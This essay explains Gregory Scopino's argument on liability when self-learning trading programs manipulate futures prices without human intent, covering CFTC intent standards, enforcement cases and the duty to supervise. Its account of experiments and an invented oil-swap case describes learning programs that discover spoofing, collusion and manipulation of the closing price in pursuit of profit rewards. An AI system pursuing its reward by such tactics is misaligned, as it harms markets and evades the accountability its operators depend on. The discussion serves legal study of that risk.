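# Gregory Scopino on intent and liability when trading algorithms cause harm that nobody intended

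## Scopino's question and the law behind it

Computer programs place a large share of the orders in the American futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. US law against market abuse, however, developed around human traders. For most offences, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, must prove that someone meant to do wrong or was at least reckless. In *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, Gregory Scopino (2016) asked whether anyone has broken the law when a trading program that revises its own strategy does something that would be illegal for a human trader. In the case he considered, nobody who wrote, ran or oversaw the program wanted that result or ignored an obvious danger of it.

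Scopino thinks a firm is most likely not liable when its trading program causes harm that nobody intended, at least under the provisions that the CFTC normally uses. He called this a possible "loophole". In a summary for Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, he noted that the trades would affect the market in the same way whether a human or a program made them, yet only the human's trades might be illegal. He proposes asking whether the firm properly supervised the people in charge of the program, as CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires, and changing the rules where that duty falls short.

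The question was hypothetical when Scopino posed it. The CFTC had already pursued high-speed trading firms, but in those cases humans had apparently directed the misconduct, or the defendants had admitted as much when they settled. He found the scenario plausible because automated trading systems called "algo bots" decide when and how to place or cancel orders without a human directing each one. His example is Dagger, a Citigroup system that a manager at the bank described in 2010 as "self-learning". People still build, program and supervise such systems. But while an investigator can usually trace a bad trade back to whoever wrote a program's fixed instructions, this is much harder once the program rewrites its own strategy in response to other programs in the market.

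### Scopino's career and writings

According to Georgetown Law, Scopino litigated at two New York firms and then joined the CFTC's Enforcement Division, where he brought civil cases over fraud and manipulative trading in derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil; futures are one kind. He later became a special counsel at the CFTC, advising on its regulations, and is now a senior counsel at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets. He was an adjunct professor at Cornell Law School when his main articles appeared, and moved to Georgetown in 2017. The articles and his later book all carry a notice that he wrote in a personal capacity, so his arguments are an experienced regulator's opinion, not CFTC policy.

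Scopino sets out his position in four works. The core of the argument is in his article on automated trading systems, part of the *Florida Law Review*'s 2015 volume, which went online in January 2016. In *Preparing Financial Regulation for the Second Machine Age*, published in the *Columbia Business Law Review*, Scopino (2015) turned to "digital intermediaries", his name for programs that take over the work of brokers and advisers. He argued for wider registration of the firms that use trading programs, and for holding the humans behind those programs to a standard of reasonable care.

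The *Connecticut Law Review* article deals with a narrower practice called "pinging", in which a fast trader sends out small test orders and immediately cancels any that do not fill. The responses reveal whether a large investor is buying or selling, and the fast trader can then trade ahead of that investor. Scopino (2015), in *The (Questionable) Legality of High-Speed "Pinging" and "Front Running"*, argued that some forms of pinging break at least four provisions of the existing statute and one regulation. Many critics of the practice had assumed that it was legal.

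Scopino drew on six earlier articles and his teaching materials for *Algo Bots and the Law* (2020). He wrote in the preface that the book has no single overarching thesis, but it does repeat the argument about supervision. Georgetown Law's profile of him lists no later work, so the book appears to be his most recent published position.

### Futures, registrants and three banned practices

A flour mill that will need wheat in July can agree in March on the price it will pay. This protects the mill if wheat becomes more expensive, but the mill overpays if wheat becomes cheaper. The buyer in such a contract is "long" and the seller is "short". Because exchanges standardise every term except the price, a trader can cancel an obligation by taking the opposite side of an identical contract. Most traders do this and never deliver or receive any wheat.

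Businesses that never trade futures still use futures prices to gauge supply and demand. Scopino opens his book by pointing out that futures markets influence what people pay for heating oil, bread and mortgages. A false price can therefore do harm well beyond the exchange.

The governing statute is the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936. Congress created the CFTC in 1974, partly because it hoped a new agency would deal better with manipulation. The Act bans manipulation but does not define it or the term "futures contract."

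The Act requires various intermediaries to register with the CFTC, including the brokerage firms customers trade through, paid advisers on futures trading, managers of pooled funds, and the people who sell for them. A "registrant" is anyone who has registered or should have. Some firms that trade only with their own money fall outside these categories, so duties that apply only to registrants do not apply to them.

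Three forbidden practices recur throughout Scopino's work.

- Banging the close means trading heavily in the last moments of a session in order to move the closing price. In 2012 the trading firm Optiver agreed to pay $14 million over allegations that it had done this in the oil market in 2007, using a rapid-fire tool nicknamed "The Hammer".
- Spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can fill it. The order creates a false impression of supply or demand. Congress banned the practice by name in 2010, and in 2013 Panther Energy Trading and its owner, Michael Coscia, paid $2.8 million to settle the CFTC's first case under the new ban.
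- Wash trading means taking both sides of the same trade, which makes a market look busier than it is. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in 2013 that the agency was looking into signs of a "shocking" amount of it among high-speed firms.

A program could produce the outward pattern of all three. High-speed traders cancel most of their orders for ordinary reasons, such as a change in the price, so a cancelled order is weak evidence of spoofing. Whether it was a spoof depends on the trader's intent when placing it. Two programs belonging to one firm may also trade with each other by chance, which looks like a wash trade, and some exchanges offer tools to limit such self-trading.

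### Five standards of fault

Scopino sets out five standards that a legal claim may impose, ranked by how hard each is to prove. The higher standards require scienter, a guilty state of mind, which in this field means intent or recklessness.

Strict liability is the lowest standard. Even an accidental breach counts, because the defendant's state of mind does not matter. For example, to prove that a commodity trading advisor unlawfully failed to register, the CFTC need only show that the advisor had to register and did not.

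The next standard is negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Scopino's example is a section of the Act that bars advisers and fund operators from engaging in business that "operates as a fraud" on their clients. Federal courts have held that the CFTC can win such a case without proving scienter. This is not a pure example of negligence, though, because a federal appeals court held in 1979 that the adviser must have intended the act itself, even if the adviser did not know that it would defraud anyone. That requirement leaves room for argument when a program, rather than the adviser, selected the act.

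The CFTC defines recklessness as conduct that falls so far short of ordinary care that the person can hardly have failed to realise what was going on. Recklessness is the minimum for a claim of fraud-based manipulation, meaning the use of a deceptive scheme in the market, under a rule the CFTC adopted in 2011. A firm would clearly be reckless if it switched on a program after its own tests had shown the program banging the close.

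Intent means doing something on purpose. Scopino found that courts applying the Act rarely analyse the idea in depth, because the defendant in most fraud cases plainly knew what he was doing. Some courts ask only whether the conduct was intentional "as opposed to accidental", which is a fairly low bar. Scopino gives the example of fraud on a customer, which is intentional only if the person knows that what he tells the customer is false. Wash trading and spoofing also require at least intent.

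Specific intent is the hardest to prove, because the defendant must have wanted a particular result. Scopino gives the example of larceny, which a person commits only if he takes someone else's property meaning to keep it. The main example in the futures markets is price manipulation, where the CFTC must show that the trader's "purpose or conscious object" was a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand. A trader who buys heavily for ordinary reasons and unintentionally distorts the price has not manipulated it.

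When the law requires recklessness or a more culpable state of mind, a court has to find that state of mind in one or more human beings. A company is a legal person, but it acts and knows things only through its people, and a program is not a legal person.

Negligence differs from the others in this series, and Scopino's approach depends on the difference. He quotes the legal scholar Laurie Levenson, who wrote that negligence "is actually not a state of mind" but a standard of conduct that people must meet whatever they are thinking. Lawyers nonetheless often speak of it as a mental state. Two firms might run the same faulty program. One tests it for weeks, caps the size of its orders and has staff watch the screen, while the other takes none of these precautions. If neither firm intended any harm, a court that looked only for intent would have to treat them alike. A court applying a negligence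 standard could compare what each firm did with what a careful firm would have done, and hold only the second one liable.

Recklessness is harder to classify. Some writers argue that it is also fundamentally a standard of conduct, since it depends on what a person should have known. Scopino cites that view, but he also cites a federal appeals court that treats recklessness in securities fraud as partly a matter of the defendant's actual state of mind. For his own purposes, he groups recklessness with intent as a guilty state of mind.

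### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call harms of this general kind "responsibility gaps". Andreas Matthias used the phrase in *The responsibility gap* (2004) for machine actions that nobody controls well enough to take responsibility for, so that blaming anyone in the usual way would offend our sense of justice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) credit him with introducing the problem. John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal" in the Irish Times (2023), which reported that it was now the subject of lively debate.

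Matthias starts from the premise that people are responsible for an act only if they control it, which means they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. This works well enough for ordinary machines, because the manufacturer specifies how the device will behave and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. For example, a candle's owner is to blame if it burns down the house, but the manufacturer is to blame if it explodes.

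Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that studies traffic and adjusts itself to shorten waiting times. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and that nobody could have predicted what it would do that day. Nor was the error a defect in the usual sense, because the designer of a system that learns by trial and error has to let it make mistakes. Human supervision may not help either, because some machines, such as trading programs that act in millionths of a second, work too fast or with too much information for a person to check them as they run.

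A philosopher coined the phrase "responsibility gap". In the Florida article, Scopino uses the word "loophole" instead. The preface to his book mentions "regulatory gaps", but there he is referring to people and firms that develop software for the derivatives markets and escape regulation.

Scopino's problem is also narrower than Matthias's. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and concludes that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close the gap. Scopino's hypothetical rules out intent and recklessness but expressly leaves open that somebody was negligent, in which case a person can still be liable. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers, but he sets this aside as "a different point". Scopino builds his case on a similar point, the care that people take over a machine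 whose particular acts they cannot foresee. If they took all reasonable care and the program still manipulated the market, a gap in Matthias's sense would remain. Scopino accepts that outcome. Under his proposed negligence standard, nobody would be liable for an act that a person following the industry's best practices could not have predicted or prevented.

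## Deciding whether anyone intended the harm

Most of the CFTC's market abuse claims require at least recklessness, and a court has to find that state of mind in the firm's people, not in its program. Scopino therefore argues that such a claim fails if none of those people intended the trades or recklessly ignored the risk of them, regardless of how the trades affected the price.

Federal appeals courts disagree about how to determine a company's state of mind. Some require that the particular employee who did the act had a guilty mind, while others let a plaintiff combine the mental states of several people. Scopino thinks the dispute makes no difference when an algorithm causes harm that nobody intended, because both approaches rely on the mental states of humans.

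Other lawyers had pointed out that intent is hard to prove when a computer places the trades. Scopino considers a harder case, in which nobody intended the harm. Better records might expose a trader who is hiding a plan, but they cannot help the CFTC prove intent in this case because there was none.

Only one of the trading bans that Scopino examines imposes strict liability. It forbids buying above the lowest price offered or selling below the highest price bid. The CFTC does not apply it where an exchange's computers match orders automatically, as most exchanges' computers now do, so it is of little use against trading programs.

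### An invented case

In an invented example, a firm holds an oil swap, a contract whose payout depends on the closing price of oil futures. The swap covers 2,000,000 barrels, so the firm gains $20,000 for every cent the closing price rises. The firm also runs a learning program that trades oil futures, and its developers reward the program for the firm's total profit, including profit on the swap. One afternoon the program buys heavily in the last two minutes of trading and raises the closing price by 5 cents, which earns the firm $100,000 on the swap before trading costs. Nobody at the firm wanted this or ignored an obvious risk of it.

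A program could learn this tactic without any concept of a false price. During training it tries many trading patterns, and those that earn more become more likely. Buying late is expensive, because the program pays more as the price rises and may later have to sell at a loss. But the tactic is profitable whenever those costs are less than $100,000, and training would then reinforce it.

| Claim | State of mind the CFTC must prove | Result in the invented case |
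|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation | Specific intent to create an artificial price | Fails, because nobody wanted one |
| Banging the close, under the 2010 ban | Intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading at the close | Fails unless someone was reckless |
| Fraud-based manipulation, under Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | Fails unless someone was reckless |
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel an order before anyone fills it | Does not fit, because the program wanted its orders filled |
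| Wash trading | Intent to avoid genuine market risk | Does not fit, because outsiders sold to the program |

To prove price manipulation, the CFTC must show four things: (1) the defendant could influence the price, (2) an artificial price existed, (3) the defendant caused it, and (4) the defendant specifically intended to cause it. The CFTC could probably prove the first and third against the firm. It would have an argument on the second, since the late buying had more to do with the swap than with supply and demand for oil. The claim would still fail on the fourth, because the firm's staff intended to make a profit, as every trading firm does, and did not specifically intend to cause an artificial price.

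A violation of Rule 180.1, the fraud-based rule that the CFTC adopted in 2011, is easier to prove because recklessness is enough and the CFTC need not show that the price moved. But it would have to show that the purchases were a manipulative or deceptive device, which the firm could dispute because they were real trades at real prices. The CFTC also said when it adopted the rule that the rule "does not reach inadvertent mistakes or negligence."

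Small changes to the facts would make the other two claims, spoofing and wash trading, relevant, but they would still fail. If the program had posted large buy orders and cancelled them once the price rose, that would look like spoofing, but the CFTC reads the ban as requiring more than recklessness. If two of the firm's programs had traded with each other, the CFTC would have to show for wash trading that someone meant to cancel out the risk of the trade when starting it. Scopino finds the exact standard for wash trading unclear and thinks it may amount to specific intent.

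A human trader who made the same purchases would be much easier to hold liable. The CFTC may use circumstantial evidence to prove intent, and the swap would give the trader an obvious motive. Courts may also presume that people intend the natural and probable consequences of what they do. That presumption is much weaker against the firm's developers, because they chose a goal and a training method but never chose to buy in the last two minutes. A court would have to decide whether a distorted close was a natural consequence of the developers' choices.

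### Optiver, Coscia and Wilson

In the cases Scopino discusses, investigators had evidence of what people wanted. Optiver's traders had talked openly about "hammering" and bullying the oil price. The CFTC's complaint against Donald Wilson and his firm, DRW, drew on statements by Wilson and his employees. Scopino quotes Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, who told a Senate committee in 2014 that such evidence would become rarer: "Algorithms don't brag on the phone that they just 'hammered the market'".

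After Michael Coscia's 2013 settlement, federal prosecutors charged him with crimes over the same kind of trading. In November 2015, a Chicago jury convicted him on six counts of commodities fraud and six of spoofing. It was the first criminal conviction under the 2010 ban. He received a three-year prison sentence, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2017.

The design of Coscia's software helped to convict him. His programs placed a small order that he wanted filled and much larger orders on the other side of the market, then cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The trading data fitted that account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. Because a person had specified when the programs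 should cancel the large orders, their design was evidence of that person's plan.

A learning program might produce the same data, but no programmer could testify to receiving such an instruction. The code would show how the program learns and what its developers rewarded, but it might not show why the program placed a particular order. Even a complete explanation of that order might reveal nothing about a human's purpose. Coscia's conviction shows that automation does not protect a person who designs a scheme, which Scopino never disputed, but it does not address his hypothetical.

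In the Wilson case, the CFTC accused DRW of banging the close in 2011 in an interest-rate futures contract whose daily settlement price depended partly on bids near the end of trading. DRW held a large position that gained when that price rose, and it placed many bids then. The case survived a motion to dismiss in 2014 and went to trial before a judge without a jury. In November 2018, Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for Wilson and DRW on every claim.

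DRW believed that the contract was worth more than its settlement price, and other traders could have accepted its bids. Sullivan held that the CFTC had to prove that DRW meant to create an artificial price, not just to affect the price, and that it had not shown the price was artificial. The ruling came after Scopino's article and supports his view that price manipulation is very hard to prove. It also shows that the difficulty is not limited to machines, because the claim failed even though DRW's people knew about the bids and how they affected settlement.

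Commentators complained about the difficulty of proving intent long before trading programs could learn. Scopino cites two law professors, Jerry Markham, who in 1991 called manipulation "the unprosecutable crime", and Charles Pouncy, who warned that a demanding intent requirement protects wrongdoers as well as innocent traders, because a defendant controls much of the evidence about his own motives. Self-learning programs add defendants who truthfully deny that they meant to manipulate the market.

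### Experiments with learning traders

Whether Scopino's gap matters in practice depends partly on whether programs discover abusive tactics by themselves. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, tests this in a simulated market where a few speculators have better information than everyone else. The economists replaced those speculators with programs that used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program repeats actions that have earned rewards. The programs learned to hold back from competing and kept their profits above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

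The programs made the market less competitive in two ways. Under some conditions, they learned to retaliate when prices suggested that a rival was trading too aggressively. Under others, they shared a flaw in how they learned, so they all avoided aggressive trading after a few bad results, even where it would have been profitable. The second mechanism reduced competition without anything resembling a plan.

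Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman came closer to the invented oil case in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023). One trader in their simulation held contracts outside the market whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from trades inside it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find some of this trader's strategies. The trader did worse on its trades inside the market, but its gains on the outside contracts more than made up for that. This confirms that the strategy in the oil example can be profitable. It is weaker evidence that manipulation arises by accident, because the researchers set out to study a manipulator and gave the trader a stake in the benchmark.

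The computer scientist David Byrd studied spoofing in a simulated stock market in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). He first ran a hand-written spoofing program and trained a second program to recognise its pattern of orders. He then replaced the spoofer with a learning trader whose only goal was profit, and it learned to spoof on its own. Finally, he used the recogniser to reduce the trader's reward whenever its behaviour resembled spoofing. The trader stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than it would have by spoofing.

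Takanobu Mizuta had obtained a similar result in 2020 with a different method. In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?*, he used a genetic algorithm, which generates many trading strategies and repeatedly combines and alters the most profitable ones. Mizuta did not instruct it to manipulate the simulated market, but the best strategy it found was manipulation.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and three fellow economists, gives some of the clearest numbers, though for shop-style pricing rather than trading. The economists had learning programs set prices against each other, choosing from 15 possible prices, and ran the experiment 1,000 times for each setting. The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over full competition. When the economists forced one program to cut its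 price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

These results make Scopino's hypothetical more plausible than it was when he published it. They do not show how often such cases occur on a real exchange, where conditions change constantly and a program cannot repeat the same situation hundreds of thousands of times. The training method also matters, because a program can learn that its own orders move the market if it trains in a simulation that responds to them or keeps learning while it trades, but not if it learns only from recorded prices, which its orders cannot change.

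### When releasing a learning program is reckless

The experiments also bear on recklessness. Scopino acknowledges that a person who operates a trading program could be reckless in controlling or supervising it, and that some of the ordinary claims would then work, though he excludes this possibility from his hypothetical. But whether someone was reckless or only negligent depends on how obvious the danger was, and a danger becomes more obvious as researchers publish demonstrations of it.

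Suppose the developers in the oil example knew about these experiments but still tied the program's reward to a swap that settles on the closing price, let the program trade at the close, and never tested how it would trade then. The CFTC could call that reckless. Scopino quotes a federal appeals court that described recklessness as "an egregious refusal to see the obvious, or to investigate the doubtful", and the developers would have failed to investigate a danger that their reward design created.

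The firm would answer that it knew only of a general possibility, that any program that learns from profit might learn something illegal. If knowing this were enough, every firm that used such a program would be reckless from the start. Recklessness requires an extreme departure from ordinary care, so a court would also consider what other firms do. A firm that ran reasonable tests and missed the tactic has a good defence, even if a better test would have caught it.

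The firm's answer is convincing where the warning was general and the firm took precautions, but much less convincing where the firm gave the program a direct stake in a price it could move. The gap is therefore narrower than it first appears. It covers firms that did not know of a specific danger and had no obvious reason to look for one, and firms whose checks were careless but not outrageously so. But for spoofing and price manipulation, the gap is as wide as Scopino says, because recklessness is not enough to prove either claim.

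### Other scholars on intent

The law professor Gina-Gail Fletcher reaches a similar conclusion in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021). She argues that the law ties liability for manipulation to a state of mind that algorithms cannot legally form, and that the intent of the human behind an algorithm is nearly impossible to establish except in the most egregious cases. Her main concern is deterrence, because firms that expect to escape punishment when their programs manipulate a market have less reason to prevent it. Scopino concentrates on cases where no human intended the harm, while Fletcher's argument also covers people who did intend it but whose intent cannot be proved.

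In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee starts from a different problem, which is that even developers cannot explain the decisions some programs make. He agrees with Scopino that the usual tests of intent do not work for such programs, but he proposes changing the tests to a sliding scale. Courts would keep the ordinary requirements when a program is transparent or a human closely supervises it, and relax them as the program becomes more opaque and independent. Scopino does not change the meaning of intent and instead looks for a claim that does not require it.

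Bathaee's argument is also a problem for Scopino. If nobody can explain why a program acted, it is hard to say whether anyone could have foreseen the act. Foreseeability matters to negligence as well as to intent, so basing liability on carelessness instead of intent avoids only part of the problem.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts keep considering intent by using a system's observable behaviour as evidence about the people responsible for it. Like Scopino, they would place liability on humans and companies. They would not make software a legal person, a question he leaves aside. Courts would use how consistently the system pursues a goal as a proxy for intent, its capacity to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for a standard of care. A court would then determine how developers, the firms that deploy the system,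 and users each contributed to the result, and divide responsibility among them.

In the oil example, the program bought late when the swap was in place. An investigator could apply this method by rerunning the program without the swap to see whether the late buying disappeared. If it did, the program had clearly learned to pursue a higher close. Scopino cites a similar idea from the economist Craig Pirrong, who would infer human traders' intent by comparing their trades with those of a competitive trader seeking only ordinary profits.

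The inference must be about a person's state of mind, however. Evidence that the program pursued a higher closing price might show that a developer designed it to do so, or that the danger was obvious enough to make someone reckless. In Scopino's hypothetical, neither is true. A court that still treated the program's goal as the firm's intent would be changing the law, because it would be attributing the goal to the firm rather than using it as evidence of what anyone there wanted. Scott O'Malia, then a CFTC commissioner, seemed willing to make that change in 2011, when he wrote that trading platforms should not be immune from "the imputation of scienter". Scopino quotes the remark in a footnote but does not build on it.

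## Judging whether the firm supervised its program

When claims based on intent fail, Scopino would have the CFTC charge the firm with failing to supervise its staff. CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires each registrant to "diligently supervise" how its partners, officers, employees and agents handle customer accounts, along with everything else they do in the registered business.

The CFTC adopted the rule in 1978 to protect customers from fraud and manipulation by the firms they dealt with. It had first proposed a list of specific supervisory steps but chose a broad duty instead. Scopino argues that this breadth lets the agency apply the rule to trading programs, and he presents himself as the first to suggest it.

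The duty to supervise applies to a firm's employees and agents. A program cannot be either, so the CFTC cannot simply argue that the firm failed to supervise its program. It has to ask whether the firm made sure that the people who built, tested and watched the program did that work properly. Scopino's (2020) book chapter *Adequately Supervising the Overseers of Algo Bots* offers a slogan that begins "Keep a watchful eye on your computerized trading systems", but the chapter's title describes the legal duty more exactly, because the firm must supervise the people who oversee the program. The rule works poorly when one person writes and runs a program alone, because that person has nobody to supervise.

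### Two ways to break the rule

The CFTC can prove a breach by showing that the firm's supervisory system was inadequate, for example because it had no procedures for detecting wrongdoing or did not train staff in the rules. It can also prove a breach by showing that the firm had an adequate system but did not follow it diligently. Either way, the agency must establish how the system worked, what each person was supposed to do, and which duties someone neglected.

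The CFTC can penalize a firm for failing to supervise without proving that anyone broke another law. Zwirb, in *FCM Penalized for Failure of Supervision with No Underlying Violation of Law*, warned that firms in the market "might not be fully aware" of this. Scopino uses this to avoid the problem of intent, because the CFTC does not have to prove the state of mind that a price manipulation or wash trading claim would require.

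The rule does not impose strict liability, however. When the CFTC proposed it in 1977, the agency wrote that an employee's wrongdoing often points to poor supervision but does not prove it. In a 1995 case against Murlas Commodities, the firm's system had failed to prevent a substantial number of violations. But these were spread over two years and made up a small part of the firm's business, so the CFTC would not infer that poor supervision had caused them. Under a 1985 decision, a firm has a duty to investigate only once it can reasonably be expected to know of a problem.

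Scopino concludes from decisions like these that the test is reasonableness, as it is for negligence, though he acknowledges that no decision had stated this explicitly. He also thinks the decisions compare the defendant with a "reasonably prudent registrant", who knows more than an ordinary careful person. This registrant has read the CFTC's guidance, its staff advisories and the explanations it publishes with new rules. A firm that had never heard of banging the close could not use that as an excuse.

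### Platforms that favoured the dealer

Scopino relies most on two cases about currency dealers whose software treated customers unfairly. Both cases involved "slippage", the change in price between when a customer places an order and when the dealer fills it.

Suppose a customer of Forex Capital Markets (FXCM) clicked to buy euros at $1.3000. FXCM then made a matching trade with a bank or other supplier. If the supplier's price had risen to $1.3002, the customer paid $1.3002, but if it had fallen to $1.2998, the customer still paid $1.3000 and FXCM kept the difference. In its 2011 order *In the Matter of Forex Capital Markets LLC*, the CFTC found that this had happened thousands of times a day for more than two years. More than 57,000 customers lost about $8.26 million in total.

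The CFTC faulted FXCM for both kinds of supervisory failure. The staff who set up the platforms had not built a system that prevented one-sided slippage, and those who monitored the platforms had not noticed it. FXCM agreed to repay the $8.26 million, pay a $6 million penalty and hire an outside monitor for three years. The National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, imposed a further $2 million penalty. The CFTC did not accuse FXCM of fraud, and Scopino suggests that a guilty state of mind may have been too hard to prove.

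FXDirectDealer (FXDD) used a different method with a similar result. If the price moved more than 2 "pips" (the small units in which dealers quote currency prices), FXDD's software filled the order at the original price if that benefited FXDD and rejected it if that benefited the customer. According to CFTC (2013), this cost more than 24,900 customer accounts a total of $1,828,261. FXDD had to repay that sum and pay a penalty of $914,131, and it paid the same amount to the National Futures Association.

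These cases show that the CFTC treats overseeing software as part of supervising staff. They are weaker precedents for a program that devises its own tactics, because both dealers' software followed fixed settings. Someone at each firm could have found the unfairness by reading those settings or comparing a sample of orders. David Meister, then the CFTC's enforcement director, described platforms "secretly designed to favor the house", which sounds more like a deliberate scheme than a lapse.

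In a separate statement on the FXCM case, Commissioner Scott O'Malia supported the settlement but thought the CFTC needed stricter standards for supervising electronic systems, because FXCM had apparently relied on its programming "in lieu of robust supervision and monitoring". He wanted the agency to "look past the black box" to the people who design, run and supervise the technology. He wrote that it could no longer assume there was no violation without "a person holding the smoking gun". Scopino's proposal follows this advice about looking to people, but does not depend on O'Malia's earlier, more radical suggestion of imputing scienter to trading platforms.

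### Alerts that nobody switched on

The Open E Cry case is more useful for judging how a firm should monitor trading. The broker's software counted each minimum price movement, or "tick", in Russian ruble futures as $2.50 instead of $25, so customers' losses looked a tenth of their real size.

On the night of June 3–4, 2010, a customer named Marat Yunusov exploited the fault. He traded against himself, using one account at Open E Cry and another at a second broker, and arranged for the Open E Cry account to lose on every ruble trade. It lost about $9 million, which the software displayed as $900,000. The account's profits on British pound futures, which he also traded against himself, kept the displayed balance positive. Yunusov apparently planned to withdraw the winnings from the second broker and abandon the losses at Open E Cry. Legal action stopped him from collecting the money, but Open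 E Cry still had to contribute about $7.5 million of its own money.

The CFTC identified two failures of supervision in its 2012 settlement, *In the Matter of Open E Cry LLC*. The first concerned the fault, which had existed for seven months. A nightly report listed the discrepancies it caused, including 59 of more than $10,000 and one of almost $1.5 million. Staff read these reports for other purposes but did not follow up on the discrepancies.

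The second failure concerned the alerts. Open E Cry's monitoring software could email risk staff when a customer traded unusually heavily, but the firm had not set up any system-wide alerts. It said it had told night staff to set their own computers to sound an alarm for any order of 25 contracts or more. None had the alarm turned on that night, although Yunusov's account reached that threshold 205 times. The staff were also supposed to watch the trades on screen, but they missed 372 losing ruble trades in about seven hours. Open E Cry paid $250,000, and the CFTC acknowledged that the firm had quickly added new alerts afterwards.

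A stock market case is a closer parallel to Scopino's problem. In 2013, the market's self-regulators fined the broker Newedge for failing to stop customers who used computer-driven trading to manipulate prices over nearly four years. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Scopino cites, the suspect trading included spoofing, wash trades and attempts to move closing prices. Employees, exchanges and an outside consultant had all raised concerns. Newedge's duty to supervise arose under different rules, but the case is an example of regulators using that kind of duty against automated manipulation.

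### Fault without an underlying violation

FCStone's case shows what happens when nobody has broken another rule, unlike Open E Cry's, in which Yunusov had committed fraud. In 2008, two customers of FCStone, a broker, built up a huge position in natural gas options that they could not afford to keep. FCStone had to take over the account and lost about $127 million. The CFTC fined it $1.5 million for inadequate controls on customers' credit and on the concentration of their positions, and charged no separate violation (CFTC 2013).

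To show what FCStone should have done, the CFTC cited earlier decisions, its own rules, explanations of rules dating back to the 1980s and a 2001 staff report. Scopino says that when something goes badly wrong at a registrant, the CFTC can probably find enough material to build a case against it. He thinks this approach makes sense if the standard is what a reasonably prudent registrant would do, since such a firm would have known about the staff report. But FCStone settled, and he is unsure whether a court would let the agency derive a duty from such varied sources.

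The 2001 case against the broker LFG comes closest to Scopino's hypothetical. Two Japanese firms traded through LFG using omnibus accounts, in which a foreign broker pools its customers' trades. Their orders left each account with about as many contracts to buy as to sell for the same month, which looked like wash trading. The CFTC concluded that the trades were apparently not wash sales, but it still found LFG at fault because the orders were unusual enough that LFG should have asked about them. LFG had no written procedures for monitoring these accounts, and nobody was responsible for doing so.

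A firm may have to investigate trades that turn out to be lawful. Scopino needs this principle because a program's trades may look like wash trading or banging the close without meeting the legal definition. LFG is an imperfect precedent because it involved customers' orders, not the broker's own program, and a Japanese court later convicted the heads of one of the firms of defrauding customers.

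### The program that moved the closing price

The same test applies to the invented oil firm, whose program earned $100,000 on a swap by raising the closing price. If the firm were a registrant, the CFTC would ask what a prudent registrant would have done before that afternoon and how the firm responded afterwards.

| | Evidence of diligence | Evidence of a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | A limit on late buying stops the program automatically and warns risk staff | Staff can turn the alerts off, and nobody checks |
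| Tests | Staff simulate the close with the swap in place | Staff test only whether the program makes money |
| Records | The firm knows who approved the reward and what the tests found | Nobody reviewed the decision to reward gains on the swap |
| Red flags | A supervisor halts the program and investigates the first unusual close | The program keeps running after several unusual closes or a question from the exchange |

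Scopino expects a prudent firm to have automatic controls, including alerts for suspicious trading, that let it react quickly. An emailed warning might reach the oil firm too late, since the program did all its late buying in two minutes. A hard limit on purchases near the close would protect the market better. The firm would also need to supervise the people who set the limit, or a developer could raise the limit whenever it reduced profits.

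Two cases involving ordinary software suggest how the CFTC might treat poor testing and slow repairs. FindKnowDo, a regulatory news site, reported in *CFTC Fines Firm for a Series of Minimum Net Capital Deficits* that the currency dealer IBFX had installed software without fully testing it. Lofchie's *CFTC Fines FCM for Failing to Diligently Supervise Its Employees* describes a broker that knew for six months that a program was miscalculating customers' positions before correcting the error. Lofchie advised firms to respond to technology failures as quickly as they would to misconduct by employees.

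Suppose the oil firm had taken every precaution in the table's middle column, but the program got around the limit by buying slightly earlier. Staff noticed the odd price that evening, shut the program down and changed its reward. The CFTC would have a weak case, even though the program had distorted the price and the firm had profited. If the firm had left the program running for a month, the case would be much stronger, because repeated problems are evidence that diligent supervision would have caught them.

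This partly answers the objection, in Yavar Bathaee's work on opaque programs, that nobody can foresee what such a program will do. The firm knew that the program profited from a higher closing price, so it could watch the close for any kind of trouble without having to predict the exact trades. Monitoring helps less with a tactic that resembles no known abuse, because staff would not know what pattern to look for.

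### Automated trading since Scopino's article

The CFTC has continued to bring supervision claims against firms that failed to monitor other people's trading. In 2016 it fined the broker Advantage Futures and two executives $1.5 million. Mondaq's *CFTC Orders FCM to Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reported that the broker had not responded adequately when three exchanges warned it about possible unlawful trading by a customer. The broker had written risk policies that appeared to comply with the rules, but it did not follow those policies.

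In May 2024, the CFTC ordered J.P. Morgan Securities to pay $200 million in a much larger case. For several years, the firm's surveillance systems had missed billions of order messages on one exchange, most of them from algorithmic trading firms that used J.P. Morgan's access to the market. The case supports Scopino's claim that a firm can be at fault for failing to watch automated trading, whatever the traders intended. But as in the Advantage case, customers did the trading, and no learning program had invented an abusive strategy.

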